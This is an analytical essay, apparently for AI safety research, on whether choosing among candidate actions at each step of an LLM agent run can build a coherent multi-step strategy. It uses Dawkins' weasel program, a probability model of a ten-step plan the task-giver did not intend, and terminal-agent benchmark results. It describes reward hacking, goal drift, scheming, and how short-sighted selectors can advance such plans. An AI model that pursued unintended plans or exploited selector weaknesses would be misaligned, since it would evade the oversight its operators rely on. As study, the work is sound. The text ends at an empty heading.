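# Whether per-step selection inside an agent run can build a coherent strategy

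## What is selected when an agent picks among candidate actions

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by acting. At each step, the model issues a command, and a surrounding program (the harness) carries it out and returns the result as text. An agent run, or episode, is one continuous attempt at the task, from the first instruction to submission or cut-off. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, do not change during a run. Language models sample their output at random, so the same model in the same situation may propose a good command on one draw and a poor one on the next. Some agents therefore draw several candidate actions from the model at every step, and a selector picks the one to run. The model that proposes the candidates is called the generator. The selector may be a second language model, a program or a simple rule, and some papers call it a verifier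 or a judge.

Engineers use per-step selection to make agents more reliable. A selector may make dozens of choices in a run, all by the same standard. This also raises the theoretical question of whether those choices can add up to a strategy that spans many steps, even though the weights don't change.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) prints the candidates from several such steps. In one run the agent had to merge user records from three files and label conflicting values `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`. At the fourth step the generator proposed eight commands. Five wrote a script with the required labels but did not run it, one wrote and ran such a script, one wrote a broken script, and one wrote and ran a script with the labels `a`, `b` and `c`. The selector chose the last of these, giving as its reason that the command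 wrote and executed the script in one go. The script crashed, and the transcript kept the command and its output but none of the other seven proposals. The generator then fixed the crash and checked the report against its own labels, and the check passed. At the seventh step the selector chose the only candidate that submitted the work. The benchmark's test looked for `source_a` and failed the run. Without a selector, the same generator had passed this task four times out of four.

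### The loop, step by step

At step $t$ the agent has a state $s_t$, which for a language model is a text: the instructions, the task, and every earlier action with the output it produced. The generator $G$ draws $N$ candidates from that text, independently of one another. The selector $S$ compares them and returns one, the environment $E$ executes it, and the harness appends the action and its output to the text:

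$$a_1,\dots,a_N \sim G(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad a^* = S(a_1,\dots,a_N \mid s_t), \qquad o_t = E(a^*), \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, a^*, o_t).$$

Then the loop begins again from $s_{t+1}$. The loop includes both selection and a lasting record, which are easy to confuse because they appear in the same line of the procedure.

The selector judges a command by the command itself and the transcript so far. The generator usually writes private reasoning before each command, but Bhandari and colleagues withheld it from the selector, and *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), a closely related study of terminal agents, did the same. If that reasoning contains a long plan that doesn't show in the command, the selector cannot favour the command for it. The selector is also not given its earlier verdicts, since the input template that Bhandari and colleagues print has a place for the transcript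 and the candidates but not for those verdicts.

In whole-run selection, the agent completes several runs independently and the selector keeps the best. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) notes that this choice comes only after every run has ended, so it cannot guide any action within a run. A retry, by contrast, can pass information from one run to the next without any choice among alternatives. In the method Kang and colleagues call Sequential Refine, for example, a model summarises a finished run and a new run starts with that summary. Training changes the model's weights, and the change remains after the transcripts are gone.

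### Changing outputs and changing dispositions

A disposition is what a model tends to do in a given situation, as fixed by its weights. Per-step selection changes which outputs are acted on but does not change dispositions. If the generator has a 1% chance of proposing a command on each draw, the command appears at least once in eight draws about 7.7% of the time ($1 - 0.99^8$). Even a selector that always favours the command cannot make it run more often than that at a single step, and no selector can run a command that the generator never proposes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), which compares the places where optimisation can act, likewise notes that choosing the best of several samples only returns outputs from the unaltered generator.

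Training changes the model that generates the candidate actions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training favours, describes reinforcement learning as strengthening or weakening "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that influence its actions, according to the behaviour they cause. A pattern that produced a rewarded action gains influence over later actions, including in other situations. Selecting a command does not give any pattern inside the generator more influence.

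*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) showed that the outputs of best-of-$n$ sampling follow essentially the same distribution as those of a model trained on human feedback, once the reward is rescaled in a particular way. An observer therefore cannot tell from a single output whether training or a selector shaped it, but can find out by removing the selector, because the generator then returns to its original output probabilities.

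That would settle the matter if every step were a separate question. In an agent run it is not.

### The same weights with a different history

When the generator's weights are fixed, its probabilities for the next action depend only on the text it receives. The chosen action becomes part of the next text, so the selector's choice at step 4 can change what the generator proposes at step 5 without changing the generator's weights.

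Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the clearest controlled demonstration that past mistakes lead to new ones, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named a word at each turn and asked for the running total. They also rewrote the history so that the past answers contained errors at a chosen rate. The more errors the history contained, the worse the same model did at turn 100. Larger models showed the effect too. Models that reason before answering did not, so the effect may matter less in current agents, most of which reason. Earlier context can still lead agents astray in other ways. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that several models, including some reasoning models, strayed from a goal they could otherwise keep when they had to continue another agent's transcript. *Accumulating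 Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that the opinions a model states shift as material accumulates in its context, and that its behaviour also shifts, though less.

*Learning without training* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer block (the repeating unit of a language model) gives exactly the same output for a prompt with context as it would for the prompt alone with slightly altered weights. The alteration is a matrix of rank 1, about the simplest change one can make to a matrix. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to architectures in current use. The computer never actually changes the weights, and the effect ends when the context is removed. But while a run lasts, its transcript can have the same effect as a small edit to the model, so the line between outputs and dispositions is less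 clean than it first looks.

The selector thus has two effects, and the theory that Bhandari and colleagues give for their method keeps them apart. Write $J(\pi)$ for the reward the generator can expect alone and $J(\pi_N)$ for the reward with selection among $N$ candidates. Then

$$J(\pi_N) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_N}}\big[\,g_N(s) - \epsilon_N(s)\,\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, $g_N(s)$ is what a perfect selector would gain in state $s$ from having $N$ candidates, and $\epsilon_N(s)$ is what the actual selector loses by choosing imperfectly. The bracket concerns the choice at one step. The subscript concerns where the agent finds itself: the average runs over the states that the agent reaches *with* selection, and earlier choices helped to determine those. The perfect selector in this formula values an action by the final reward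 to expect if the generator carries on alone afterwards. A short-sighted selector, one that scores a candidate by its immediate apparent merit, ignores what the action makes possible later.

### What carries an action forward

Anything a step leaves behind that affects later steps is a carrier, and there are four kinds worth telling apart.

The transcript accumulates automatically. In the merging task, the message that all checks had passed entered the transcript at the sixth step, and at the seventh the selector accepted the submission as complete and verified. A scratchpad is text that the agent writes for its own use during the run. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) studies one example, a counter that the model writes down at every step and reads back at the next. A memory file outlasts the transcript, and often the run. Wahi groups such memory with stored instructions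 and examples as "persistent text", and describes a production system in which one revision to a stored prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had added vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the new wording applied to every later input, but the system found defects no more precisely than before.

The fourth carrier is the state of the environment. Kang and colleagues describe an agent that installs the wrong package. The package stays installed even if nothing in the transcript draws attention to it or the agent's text is deleted, and it affects whether later commands succeed.

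### When a sequence of actions is a strategy

To be coherent, a strategy must have early steps that are useful only because of later ones, and the agent must find another way to the same goal when something blocks the first.

Another of Bhandari and colleagues' runs passes the first test. The agent had to write a C program that behaved the same as a compiled one, and it spent most of its first 46 steps working out the algorithm from the machine code. At step 47 the selector picked the only candidate that began drafting the program, and the agent then compared outputs and fixed differences until the attempt passed. The analysis was of no use to the task until the agent wrote the program. A transcript in which nothing goes wrong can't show whether a run passes the second test. That would require interfering with the run, for example by removing the disassembler halfway through, and seeing whether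 the agent worked out the algorithm another way.

Habit, repeated error and luck can also be mistaken for strategy. A habit is a response to a local cue, without regard to what comes later. The essay on behavioral selection gives the example of putting a closing bracket after an opening one, which is reliable and useful but involves no plan. Errors can also persist. An agent that reruns the same failing script without editing it is consistent, and so is a model whose past mistakes lead to new ones, but neither makes progress. Luck can同样 produce behavior that looks planned. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants exploitable bugs in test environments to see which agents use them, notes that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident and that an agent may open a forbidden file out of curiosity. A single successful sequence is therefore weak evidence of strategy unless it recurs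 or the agent carries it through despite an obstacle.

By these tests, the mislabelled merge report was not a strategy. The wrong labels were a deviation, an action that departs from what the task-giver intended, and they remained to the end. But no earlier step prepared for them, and when the script crashed, the agent repaired it to finish the merge and showed no sign of protecting the labels.

Three terms for agent failures need the same care. Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure in use while failing, or not attempting, the intended task. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) define it for selection among samples as exploiting the weaknesses of a learned scoring model. A flawed selector and enough candidates are sufficient to produce it, without anyone intending it. Goal drift is an agent's departure, over a run,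 from the goal it was given. Scheming is covertly pursuing a goal of one's own while appearing to comply. Scheming would normally involve a coherent strategy, but reward hacking and goal drift need not, so finding either of them in a run does not show that the agent had a plan.

### Two expectations

One view is that selection without inheritance cannot accumulate improvements. Natural selection builds complicated things because survivors pass on the traits that helped them survive, with variations, and the next round selects among the copies. Per-step selection has no such inheritance. It keeps one candidate in eight, and the choice does not change the generator that produces the next eight. Better actions at each step may well produce a better run, but on this view any plan that appears was already in the generator, which learned to plan in training, or in the standard the selector uses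 to judge candidates.

The opposite view is that the run's own record serves as inheritance. Cumulative selection requires only that each round start from what the last one kept. Reproduction is one way to meet that requirement, and a growing transcript together with a changed file system is another. For example, all eight candidates at step 5 continue from the one selected at step 4. Wahi similarly writes that persistence changes "what can accumulate across calls", and that a system can adapt with no update to its weights. But Wahi's examples are stored prompts and tuned scorers that outlast a run, so applying the same idea to a single transcript requires further argument.

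Both sides can accept that the record persists. They disagree about whether choosing an action makes further actions towards the same end more likely to appear among the candidates and to be selected. The merging task can be read both ways. A label chosen at step 4 became the standard for the check at step 6, which looks like inheritance. But the label would have had the same effect if the generator had produced it by chance with no selector present. On that reading, selection only introduced the mistake, and the record alone carried it forward. To separate the effects of selection and the record, an experimenter would have to keep the selector and wipe the record, or keep the record and replace the selector with a random draw.

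## How selection can add up without reproduction: a phrase-building program and a ten-step plan

The standard demonstration that small choices can add up comes from biology. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins describes a short computer program that has to produce a line from *Hamlet*: METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, and each could be any of 26 letters or a space. A program that types 28 characters at random gets the first one right one time in 27, and the first two right one time in 729. Its chance of typing the whole line is

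$$\left(\tfrac{1}{27}\right)^{28} \approx \frac{1}{10^{40}}.$$

Dawkins estimated that his computer would need about $10^{30}$ years to hit the line this way.

He then had the program keep its partial successes. It starts from one random line and makes many copies of it, with occasional random errors. It compares the copies with the target and keeps the closest one, even if it is closer by only one letter. It copies that one in the next round. In three runs, the program reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 rounds.

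A combination lock shows why the search is so fast. In the version in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026), the lock has 23 wheels, one for each letter of the line, and each wheel has 26 letters. Let $p$ be the chance of getting one wheel right on one try and $L$ the number of wheels. If all the wheels must be right at once, the average wait is $1/p^L$ tries. If correct wheels stay in place, the wait is at most about $L/p$ tries. At one try per second, the first search takes about $10^{25}$ years and the second about ten minutes. An extra wheel multiplies the first wait by 26 but adds only 26 tries to the second.

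Dawkins called the two procedures single-step selection and cumulative selection. Waves that sort the pebbles on a beach by size are an example of single-step selection, since the sorting happens once and for all. Dawkins allowed that in cumulative selection, results might pass from one round to the next "in some other way" than by reproduction, though he added that living things may in practice be the only cases.

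### What the program takes for granted

The phrase program has both selection and a lasting record, but its selector compares every copy with the target phrase. It can therefore select a copy with one correct letter over a copy with none, although both are equally meaningless to a reader. Dawkins himself called the program misleading on this point. Evolution has no distant target, and the standard in nature is always short-term, either survival or reproductive success.

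An agent's selector usually has a description of the task, which gives it some information about the intended result. But it normally has no description of a plan that departs from what the task-giver wanted, so it can't compare candidates with that plan. It will select the plan's steps only if each one looks good for some other reason, or if the selector's own standard happens to favour the plan.

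The program also accepts any string of letters on the way to the target. Arthur shows the effect of removing this freedom by turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If any string is allowed, this takes four changes: HEAD, TEAD, TAAD, TAID, TAIL. If every stage must be an English word, one possible route takes five: HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. In the worst case, only one order of steps works. The 23-wheel lock then takes 576 tries on average, against roughly 100 when the wheels can be solved in any order. Both are far fewer than a purely random search would need. Most plans in an agent run have a required order. For example, an agent can't run a script before writing it.

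Finally, the program must not lose correct letters too often. Arthur uses the term "error threshold" for the loss rate at which correct letters stop building up. For a sequence of $L$ letters that must come right in order, he puts the threshold at about a $1/(L+1)$ chance of losing a given correct letter in one round, which is about 9% for ten letters. Above the threshold, the search loses its early letters too often to hold a complete sequence, however good the selector is.

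### The dispute over inheritance

In Dawkins's program, each line is the offspring of an earlier one. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much reproduction matters. They usually start from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1970: individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that matter. An agent run appears to fail the third condition.

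In the 1990s, the philosophers Karen Neander and Elliott Sober argued about what selection explains. On Sober's "negative" view, selection removes variants. On Neander's "positive" view, selection also helps explain how complex traits arise in the first place, when each round builds on the last. They disagreed less than these labels suggest, since according to Arthur, Sober accepted that cumulative selection is how random variation produces adaptations. In an agent run, discarding seven commands out of eight is selection in the negative sense, but it is also selection in the positive sense only if the command that is kept changes what the generator proposes next.

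In *From survivors to replicators*, Bourrat (2013) used simulations to find out how far selection can go without heredity or reproduction. He starts with the example of granite. Weather turns its feldspar and mica into clay but leaves the quartz, so beaches end up mostly quartz although no grain reproduces. In his first model, 5,000 entities each had a fixed chance of surviving each round. The hardier ones lasted longer, but the population soon died out. Adding an entity that could produce new ones, without passing on that ability, only delayed extinction. When offspring inherited the ability at an unpredictable level, the population maintained its size, but successful traits still did not become a base for further improvements.

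Bourrat concludes from his models that selection needs neither heredity nor reproduction. But he concedes that complex adaptations are nearly impossible in a population whose members survive without reproducing, because they would take a long series of lucky mutations. On his account, heredity can arise in such a population as an adaptation, and complex adaptations become likely only after it does.

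Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, tries to explain how selection can add up without parents and offspring. He replaces inheritance with memory, an idea from the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau. A population has memory if a change in its mix of traits carries over to later generations, by whatever route. Variation that affects fitness, together with memory, is enough for what Papale calls minimal selection. Adaptations also require regeneration, the population's ability to replace lost members. Papale adds this condition because a population that can't replace its members will probably go extinct before they collect several useful changes.

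Arthur's recipe also does without a population. It applies to a single thing whose features can change, under three conditions: the features vary randomly over time, some states last longer than others, and the rate of variation stays below the error threshold. A single lock meets these conditions. So does Pando, a grove of quaking aspen whose trunks all grow from one root system. New trunks appear within 30 to 40 metres of old ones, so growth can build up where the soil is good. If new trunks could appear anywhere in the grove's 40 hectares, each would land on good soil only by luck.

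The cases he excludes are just as useful for thinking about agents. When beads fall through a series of ever finer sieves, the last sieve alone would give the same result, because nothing new arises between the sieves. He also excludes random search, because it keeps nothing from one try to the next. With 26 letters, a billion random tries can be expected to find a given sequence of about six letters, and even a billion searchers making a billion tries each would only reach about twelve.

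Arthur claims that his conditions are both necessary and sufficient, but his support for sufficiency is a single working model that meets them, which is thin support for so general a claim. In a lock that gives no sign of progress until all 23 wheels are right, the states differ in how long they last, because only the solved one is stable, yet the search gets no help before the end. Arthur could reply that the search loses correct letters as easily as it finds them, so the lock fails his third condition. Either way, for selection to add up, partial progress has to last longer than no progress, and this may or may not be true in an agent run.

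Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, defend the traditional requirement of reproduction against Charbonneau and Papale. They grant that a weak form of selection needs no reproduction, but argue that none of the proposed examples shows selection building complex adaptations, such as eyes, without parents and offspring. One example is prions, misfolded proteins that cause normal proteins to misfold in the same way. Charbonneau argued that prions have no parents, because the cell makes the proteins. Zhang and Li answer that an existing prion passes its shape to the new one, which is enough to make it a parent. They also argue that an account without reproduction would include processes that do not belong and exclude some that do.

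Zhang and Li limit their conclusion to biology and leave cultural change open, so their conclusion does not rule out accumulation in an agent run. The objection that Arthur's recipe is too liberal still has some force, because he admits that a great many processes fit it. He avoids part of the dispute by leaving the word "evolution" to biologists and claiming only that cumulative selection can happen without populations or reproduction. That weaker claim is enough here, because a strategy can build up in an agent run whether or not the run counts as evolving.

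### One run and no population

The conditions fit an agent run unevenly.

| Condition | Counterpart in an agent run | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals differ (Lewontin), or features vary at random (Arthur) | The generator draws several candidates at each step | A trained model's proposals are informed guesses |
| Some variants survive and reproduce better (Lewontin) | The selector runs one candidate and discards the others | The chosen command has no offspring |
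| Some states last longer than others (Arthur) | The chosen action enters the transcript and may change files | Once in the transcript, good and bad actions last equally well |
| Offspring resemble parents (Lewontin), or the population has memory (Papale) | The next candidates all continue from the same record | They need not resemble the last choice |
| The population replaces its members (Papale) | The generator supplies new candidates at every step | They come from the same weights whichever candidate won before |
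| Losses stay below a threshold (Arthur) | The transcript and the files keep earlier steps | The harness may shorten the transcript, and the agent may undo its own work |

The eight candidates at each step exist only for that step, and none descends from an earlier candidate, so they resemble a population only loosely. Arthur's framework suggests treating the record of the run as the thing that changes. This fits better, because there is one record, as there is one lock, and it grows by one action at a time. Selection in the lock acts on letters already in place, keeping correct ones through later rounds that would change wrong ones. In the run, it acts earlier, when the selector chooses which action to add to the record, and every added action stays there.

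Variation is the other weak point. Arthur refuses to call his process "learning", partly because nobody learns French by speaking random gibberish until French people reply. A language model's proposals are far from gibberish, and it may propose a second step that suits the first because it learned in training how such sequences go. Well-fitted steps are therefore much weaker evidence of cumulative selection in an agent than in a lock with randomly spinning wheels.

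### A plan in ten steps

A small model shows how much selection and the record can each contribute. Suppose a run completes a plan only if it makes a required deviation at each of ten steps. At each step, the generator proposes that step's deviation with probability 0.05 per draw. All the rates in this model are invented for illustration, and no experiment has measured them for a real agent.

Without a selector, the run makes one draw per step, and the chance of completing the plan is

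$$0.05^{10} \approx 1\times10^{-13}.$$

Whole-run selection among eight runs makes the chance only about eight times as large, or $8\times10^{-13}$, even if the selector always recognises and prefers a completed plan. Each run must still get every step right in a single attempt.

With per-step selection among eight candidates, the selector takes the deviation whenever at least one of them offers it. The chance that all eight draws miss is $0.95^8 \approx 0.663$, so the deviation happens with probability $1-0.95^8 \approx 0.337$. Over ten steps,

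$$\left(1-0.95^8\right)^{10} \approx 1.9\times10^{-5}.$$

Per-step selection uses the same eighty draws as whole-run selection but is more than twenty million times as likely to produce the plan. This is because whole-run selection needs all ten deviations to occur by chance in the same run, while per-step selection can take the first deviation from one set of candidates and the second from a fresh set that continues from the first.

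Now suppose that the first deviation leaves a carrier, such as a note in the transcript, which raises the chance of proposing each later deviation from 0.05 to 0.3 per draw. Without a selector, the chance of the whole plan becomes $0.05 \times 0.3^9 \approx 1\times10^{-6}$. With per-step selection, each later deviation happens with probability $1-0.7^8 \approx 0.942$, and

$$\left(1-0.95^8\right)\left(1-0.7^8\right)^{9} \approx 0.337 \times 0.586 \approx 0.20.$$

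| Arrangement | Selection | Carrier that raises later proposals | Chance of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | None | No | $1\times10^{-13}$ |
| Best of eight whole runs | After the runs end | No | $8\times10^{-13}$ |
| Best of eight at each step | At every step | No | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ |
| One run with a carrier | None | Yes | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Best of eight at each step, with a carrier | At every step | Yes | 0.20 |

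Selection alone or the carrier alone greatly raises the chance of producing the plan, but still leaves it too small to detect in a few thousand runs. Together, they produce the plan in one run out of five. The selector makes the rare first deviation fairly likely, and the carrier then makes the remaining nine common enough among the candidates that the selector usually has one to choose.

The result of 0.20 depends heavily on the invented rates. If the carrier raises the success rate of later proposals only to 0.1, the combined chance falls to about 0.002. With that rate at 0.3, the combined chance is about 0.0002 with two candidates per step, 0.016 with four, and 0.54 with sixteen. With sixteen, nearly all the remaining failures come from the first step.

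The model also assumes that a single missed step ends the plan, but many real plans can be delayed. Suppose the run has 40 steps, a missed opportunity only delays the plan, and completed deviations stay completed. The plan then succeeds if at least ten of the 40 steps produce the next deviation. If the proposal rate stays at 0.05, an ordinary run completes the plan with a probability of about $2\times10^{-5}$, and per-step selection among eight raises this to about 0.91. The record here preserves earlier deviations, as a lock keeps its correct wheels in place, but doesn't make later ones more likely.

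Raising the proposal rate makes later candidates more like the ones the selector chose before, which is the closest thing in a run to the resemblance that inheritance produces between parents and offspring. Preserving completed steps does not require this resemblance, so a sufficiently long run can build up a plan through selection and memory alone, provided that the selector favours each next step and the environment does not undo the earlier ones. Systems that also copy a promising partial run and continue it several times come closer to ordinary reproduction, but the ten-step model works without copies.

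### When the first step looks bad

So far we have assumed that the selector takes the deviation whenever one is offered, which is nearly as generous as giving it the target phrase. An indifferent selector, which picks among the eight at random, adds nothing, because a random pick from eight independent draws has the same 0.05 chance of being the deviation as a single draw. The plan's chance falls back to $10^{-13}$, or $10^{-6}$ with the carrier.

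A selector can also make the plan less likely than it would be with no selector. Suppose it rejects the first deviation whenever another option exists, but accepts the later ones. The first deviation then happens only if all eight candidates contain it, which has probability $0.05^8 \approx 4\times10^{-11}$. With the carrier in place, the plan's chance is about $2\times10^{-11}$, roughly 40,000 times lower than in a run with the same carrier and no selector. If the selector rejects the fifth step instead, the chance is about $1.4\times10^{-5}$, because by then the carrier has made it more likely that all eight candidates deviate. Rejection lowers the plan's chance most when it comes before the first deviation has changed the record.

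A selector between these extremes picks the first deviation in only some of the cases where it appears among the eight draws. To do better at that step than having no selector, it must pick the deviation in more than about 15% of those cases ($0.05/0.337$). A mild preference against the step can therefore cancel the benefit of the extra draws.

A short-sighted selector may block a plan that it would accept as a whole, because the first step has an immediate downside and helps only later. Suppose a plan starts with building a tool that the task does not obviously call for, and the other seven candidates are commands that make visible progress on the task. The selector picks one of those seven, so the tool is never there for later steps to use. Adding candidates makes this worse because it raises the chance that at least one alternative looks better.

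In Arthur's word puzzle, the route to TAIL goes from TEAL to TELL to TALL. TEAL and TELL each match TAIL in two letters, so a selector that counts matching letters scores them equally and does not favor the move to TELL. A selector that evaluated the whole route would accept that move because it leads to TALL, which has three matches.

Short-sighted selection therefore works against coherent strategies but does not rule them out. Some preparatory steps look good in their own right, as reading a file before editing it usually does. In the run by Bhandari and colleagues that spent 46 steps mostly analysing machine code, the selector accepted the long preparation, presumably because analysis looked like the sensible next step. A preparatory step can also be selected if the generator proposes it so often that few alternatives remain, or if a flaw in the selector causes it to overrate the step.

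A short-sighted selector gives no protection against a plan in which every step looks attractive by itself, and will advance that plan without representing where it leads. A selector that scores each action by the expected reward from the rest of the run can accept early steps with low immediate reward, and the policy improvement result for terminal agents assumes that kind of scoring. But to score actions well, such a selector has to predict later steps, so at least part of the strategy may lie in its forecasts.

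### How far selection can move a run

The ten-step model follows one plan with invented rates. A more general result limits how far selection can shift an agent's overall behaviour. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, the divergence is the average, over outputs produced with selection, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with selection and its probability without. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If selection changes nothing, the divergence is zero.

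When a selector keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ independent draws, the divergence from the unselected generator is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=8$ this is $2.08-0.875$, or about 1.2 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is an upper bound, not the exact divergence as earlier work had claimed, and that the true divergence may be far below it. In the paper's counterexample, which amounts to a choice between two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, however many draws the selector has, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by a different route, along with bounds for several other measures of divergence.

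These results concern one choice. The chain rule for divergence extends them to a run. Let $P_n$ be the distribution of whole runs with per-step selection among $n$ candidates, $P$ the distribution without it, and $\pi_n$ the generator and selector acting together. If the environment responds to a given action in the same way in both cases, its contribution cancels, and over $T$ steps

$$D(P_n\,\|\,P)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim P_n}\Big[D\big(\pi_n(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,G(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]\le T\left(\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}\right).$$

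Each step adds its own divergence, averaged over the states that the selected run reaches, of at most 1.2 nats. The ceiling for ten choices among eight candidates is therefore about 12 nats. Selecting among eight whole runs is a single choice, so its ceiling stays at 1.2 nats however long the runs are.

The formula assumes that the selector ranks candidates by a consistent score, which a language model comparing candidates with one another may not do. A looser ceiling of $\log n$ per choice holds for any selector, because choosing among $n$ draws cannot make any output more than $n$ times as likely. Selecting among eight whole runs can therefore multiply the chance of any particular run by at most 8, while ten per-step choices among eight can multiply it by up to $8^{10}$, or about a billion. In the ten-step model without a carrier, selection multiplied the plan's chance by about 190 million,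 a little under a fifth of that limit.

A carrier changes which records a run is likely to reach and what the generator proposes from them. It does not raise either ceiling, because the formula compares the generator with and without selection on the same record. In the ten-step model, the carrier raised the plan's probability to one in a million before any selection, so multiplying that probability by about 200,000 was enough to make the plan common.

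Selection can draw only on what the generator can already do. Wahi points out that a standard language model gives every finite sequence of allowed text some positive probability, so a behaviour can be possible for the model and still be too rare for anyone ever to sample. The ten-step plan, with a probability of $10^{-13}$, is one example. Per-step selection can bring such a sequence within practical reach.

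A large divergence is not evidence that an agent has a strategy or is doing anything wrong. Ten choices that each led an agent to test its code more carefully could produce as much divergence as the ten deviations. Wahi similarly argues that when a score is flawed, a method can move far from the original model in directions where the score is accurate, while a small shift can make a nearby exploit common.

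## Terminal agents that choose every command from several candidates

The ten-step model used invented rates. Measurements from real systems come mostly from terminal agents, which type commands into a computer's command line. Bhandari and colleagues added a selector at every turn to agents with large generators, and Kang and colleagues independently did the same with mostly smaller ones. Both set-ups include selection and a lasting record.

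Both groups wanted agents that pass more tasks and weren't looking for plans that the task-giver did not intend, so most of their results concern ordinary work. Bhandari and colleagues checked more than two thousand runs for cheating, and one of them comes close to the case that matters most here.

### Higher pass rates and shorter runs

Bhandari and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks such as repairing a crashing compiler or configuring a web server. A test program checks the result of each run. The generators were K2-Horizon-375B and Qwen3.6-35B, with 375 billion and 35 billion parameters. The selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, are stronger than both generators. In public evaluations with a different harness, Kimi-K3 alone passes about 88% of the tasks. For DeepSeek, the paper gives 82% in one place and 90% in another.

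At every turn the generator proposed four or eight commands. (With two, the results were close to those without a selector.) Each arrangement attempted every task four times, for a total of 356 runs. The last column of the table comes from an audit for reward hacking, discussed below.

| Generator | Selector | Candidates | Runs passed | Pass rate | Average turns | Flagged as reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
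| K2-Horizon | None | 1 | 261 | 73.3% | 69.5 | 2 |
| K2-Horizon | Kimi-K3 | 4 | 278 | 78.1% | 41.0 | 3 |
| K2-Horizon | DeepSeek | 4 | 277 | 77.8% | 41.2 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | Kimi-K3 | 8 | 275 | 77.2% | 33.9 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | DeepSeek | 8 | 271 | 76.1% | 36.8 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6 | None | 1 | 169 | 47.5% | 64.9 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6 | Kimi-K3 | 4 | 189 | 53.1% | 40.5 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek | 4 | 187 | 52.5% | 40.4 | 2 |
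| Qwen3.6 | Kimi-K3 | 8 | 207 | 58.1% | 34.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek | 8 | 186 | 52.2% | 34.3 | 1 |

Averaged over the two selectors, K2-Horizon's pass rate rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates and 76.7% with eight. Qwen3.6's rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four and 55.2% with eight. Going from four candidates to eight didn't help K2-Horizon, and it helped Qwen3.6 only when Kimi-K3 was the selector. With Kimi-K3 choosing from eight candidates, Qwen3.6 reached 58%, still far below Kimi-K3's pass rate when it works alone. This is consistent with the fact that a selector can only choose among commands the generator proposes.

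The runs also took about 40% fewer turns with four candidates and about 50% fewer with eight. This was partly because the selectors favoured long commands that chain several operations, so the amount of work did not necessarily fall by the same proportion. Even with fewer turns, a run with selection produced 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) as a run without it.

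Selection reduced different kinds of failure in the two generators. Without a selector, 4.2% of K2-Horizon's runs ended because it filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in, before finishing. Selecting from eight candidates cut this to 0.1%, but its share of wrong submissions hardly changed. Qwen3.6 had mostly failed by submitting wrong work, and selecting from eight candidates cut those failures from 44.9% of runs to 34.6%.

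### What the selectors prefer

Bhandari and colleagues compared each pick with a random pick from the same candidates to separate the selectors' preferences from the generators' habits. They used simple rules to sort commands into eight kinds of behaviour, such as editing a file, running a test, or only reading. The random pick is a good control for a single turn because the generator and the record are the same and only the choice differs.

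Compared with chance, the selectors more often picked commands that edit files, run tests or try out the latest edit, and less often picked commands that only read or inspect. They also avoided malformed commands and commands that repeat an earlier one with no edit in between, although for K2-Horizon the difference for repeated commands was too small to distinguish from chance.

Looping fell sharply over whole runs. Bhandari and colleagues had a language model read 360 transcripts from 36 harder tasks and flag those in which the agent repeated a failed action at least three times without changing its approach. For K2-Horizon, the share fell from 24% to 10% with four candidates and 8% with eight. For Qwen3.6, it fell from 42% to 26% with four and 24% with eight. A third of K2-Horizon's failed runs without a selector reran a failed command, compared with a tenth of those with one. This improvement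 among failed runs suggests that the overall drop doesn't simply reflect passing runs looking better to the judge.

The selectors' instructions partly explain this. Selectors had to penalise any candidate "that repeats an action already shown not to work", so the fall in looping mostly shows that they followed their instructions. It also shows that applying one standard at each turn can change an entire run without a plan. To avoid repeating a failed command, a selector has to look back at the transcript, but it doesn't need to know what should happen ten turns later.

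In K2-Horizon's results, the selectors' turn-by-turn preference against repeated commands was barely detectable, yet looping over whole runs fell by more than half. Part of the explanation may be that a repeated failure in the transcript makes further repetition more likely, as Sinha and colleagues' work on past errors would suggest. Preventing a few early repeats would then prevent many later ones. The two measures also define looping differently, so the gap may mean less than it seems to. Comparing the generator's proposals in runs with and without a selector would help to test the transcript explanation, because a selector can affect those proposals only through the transcript.

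### Why better single choices can add up

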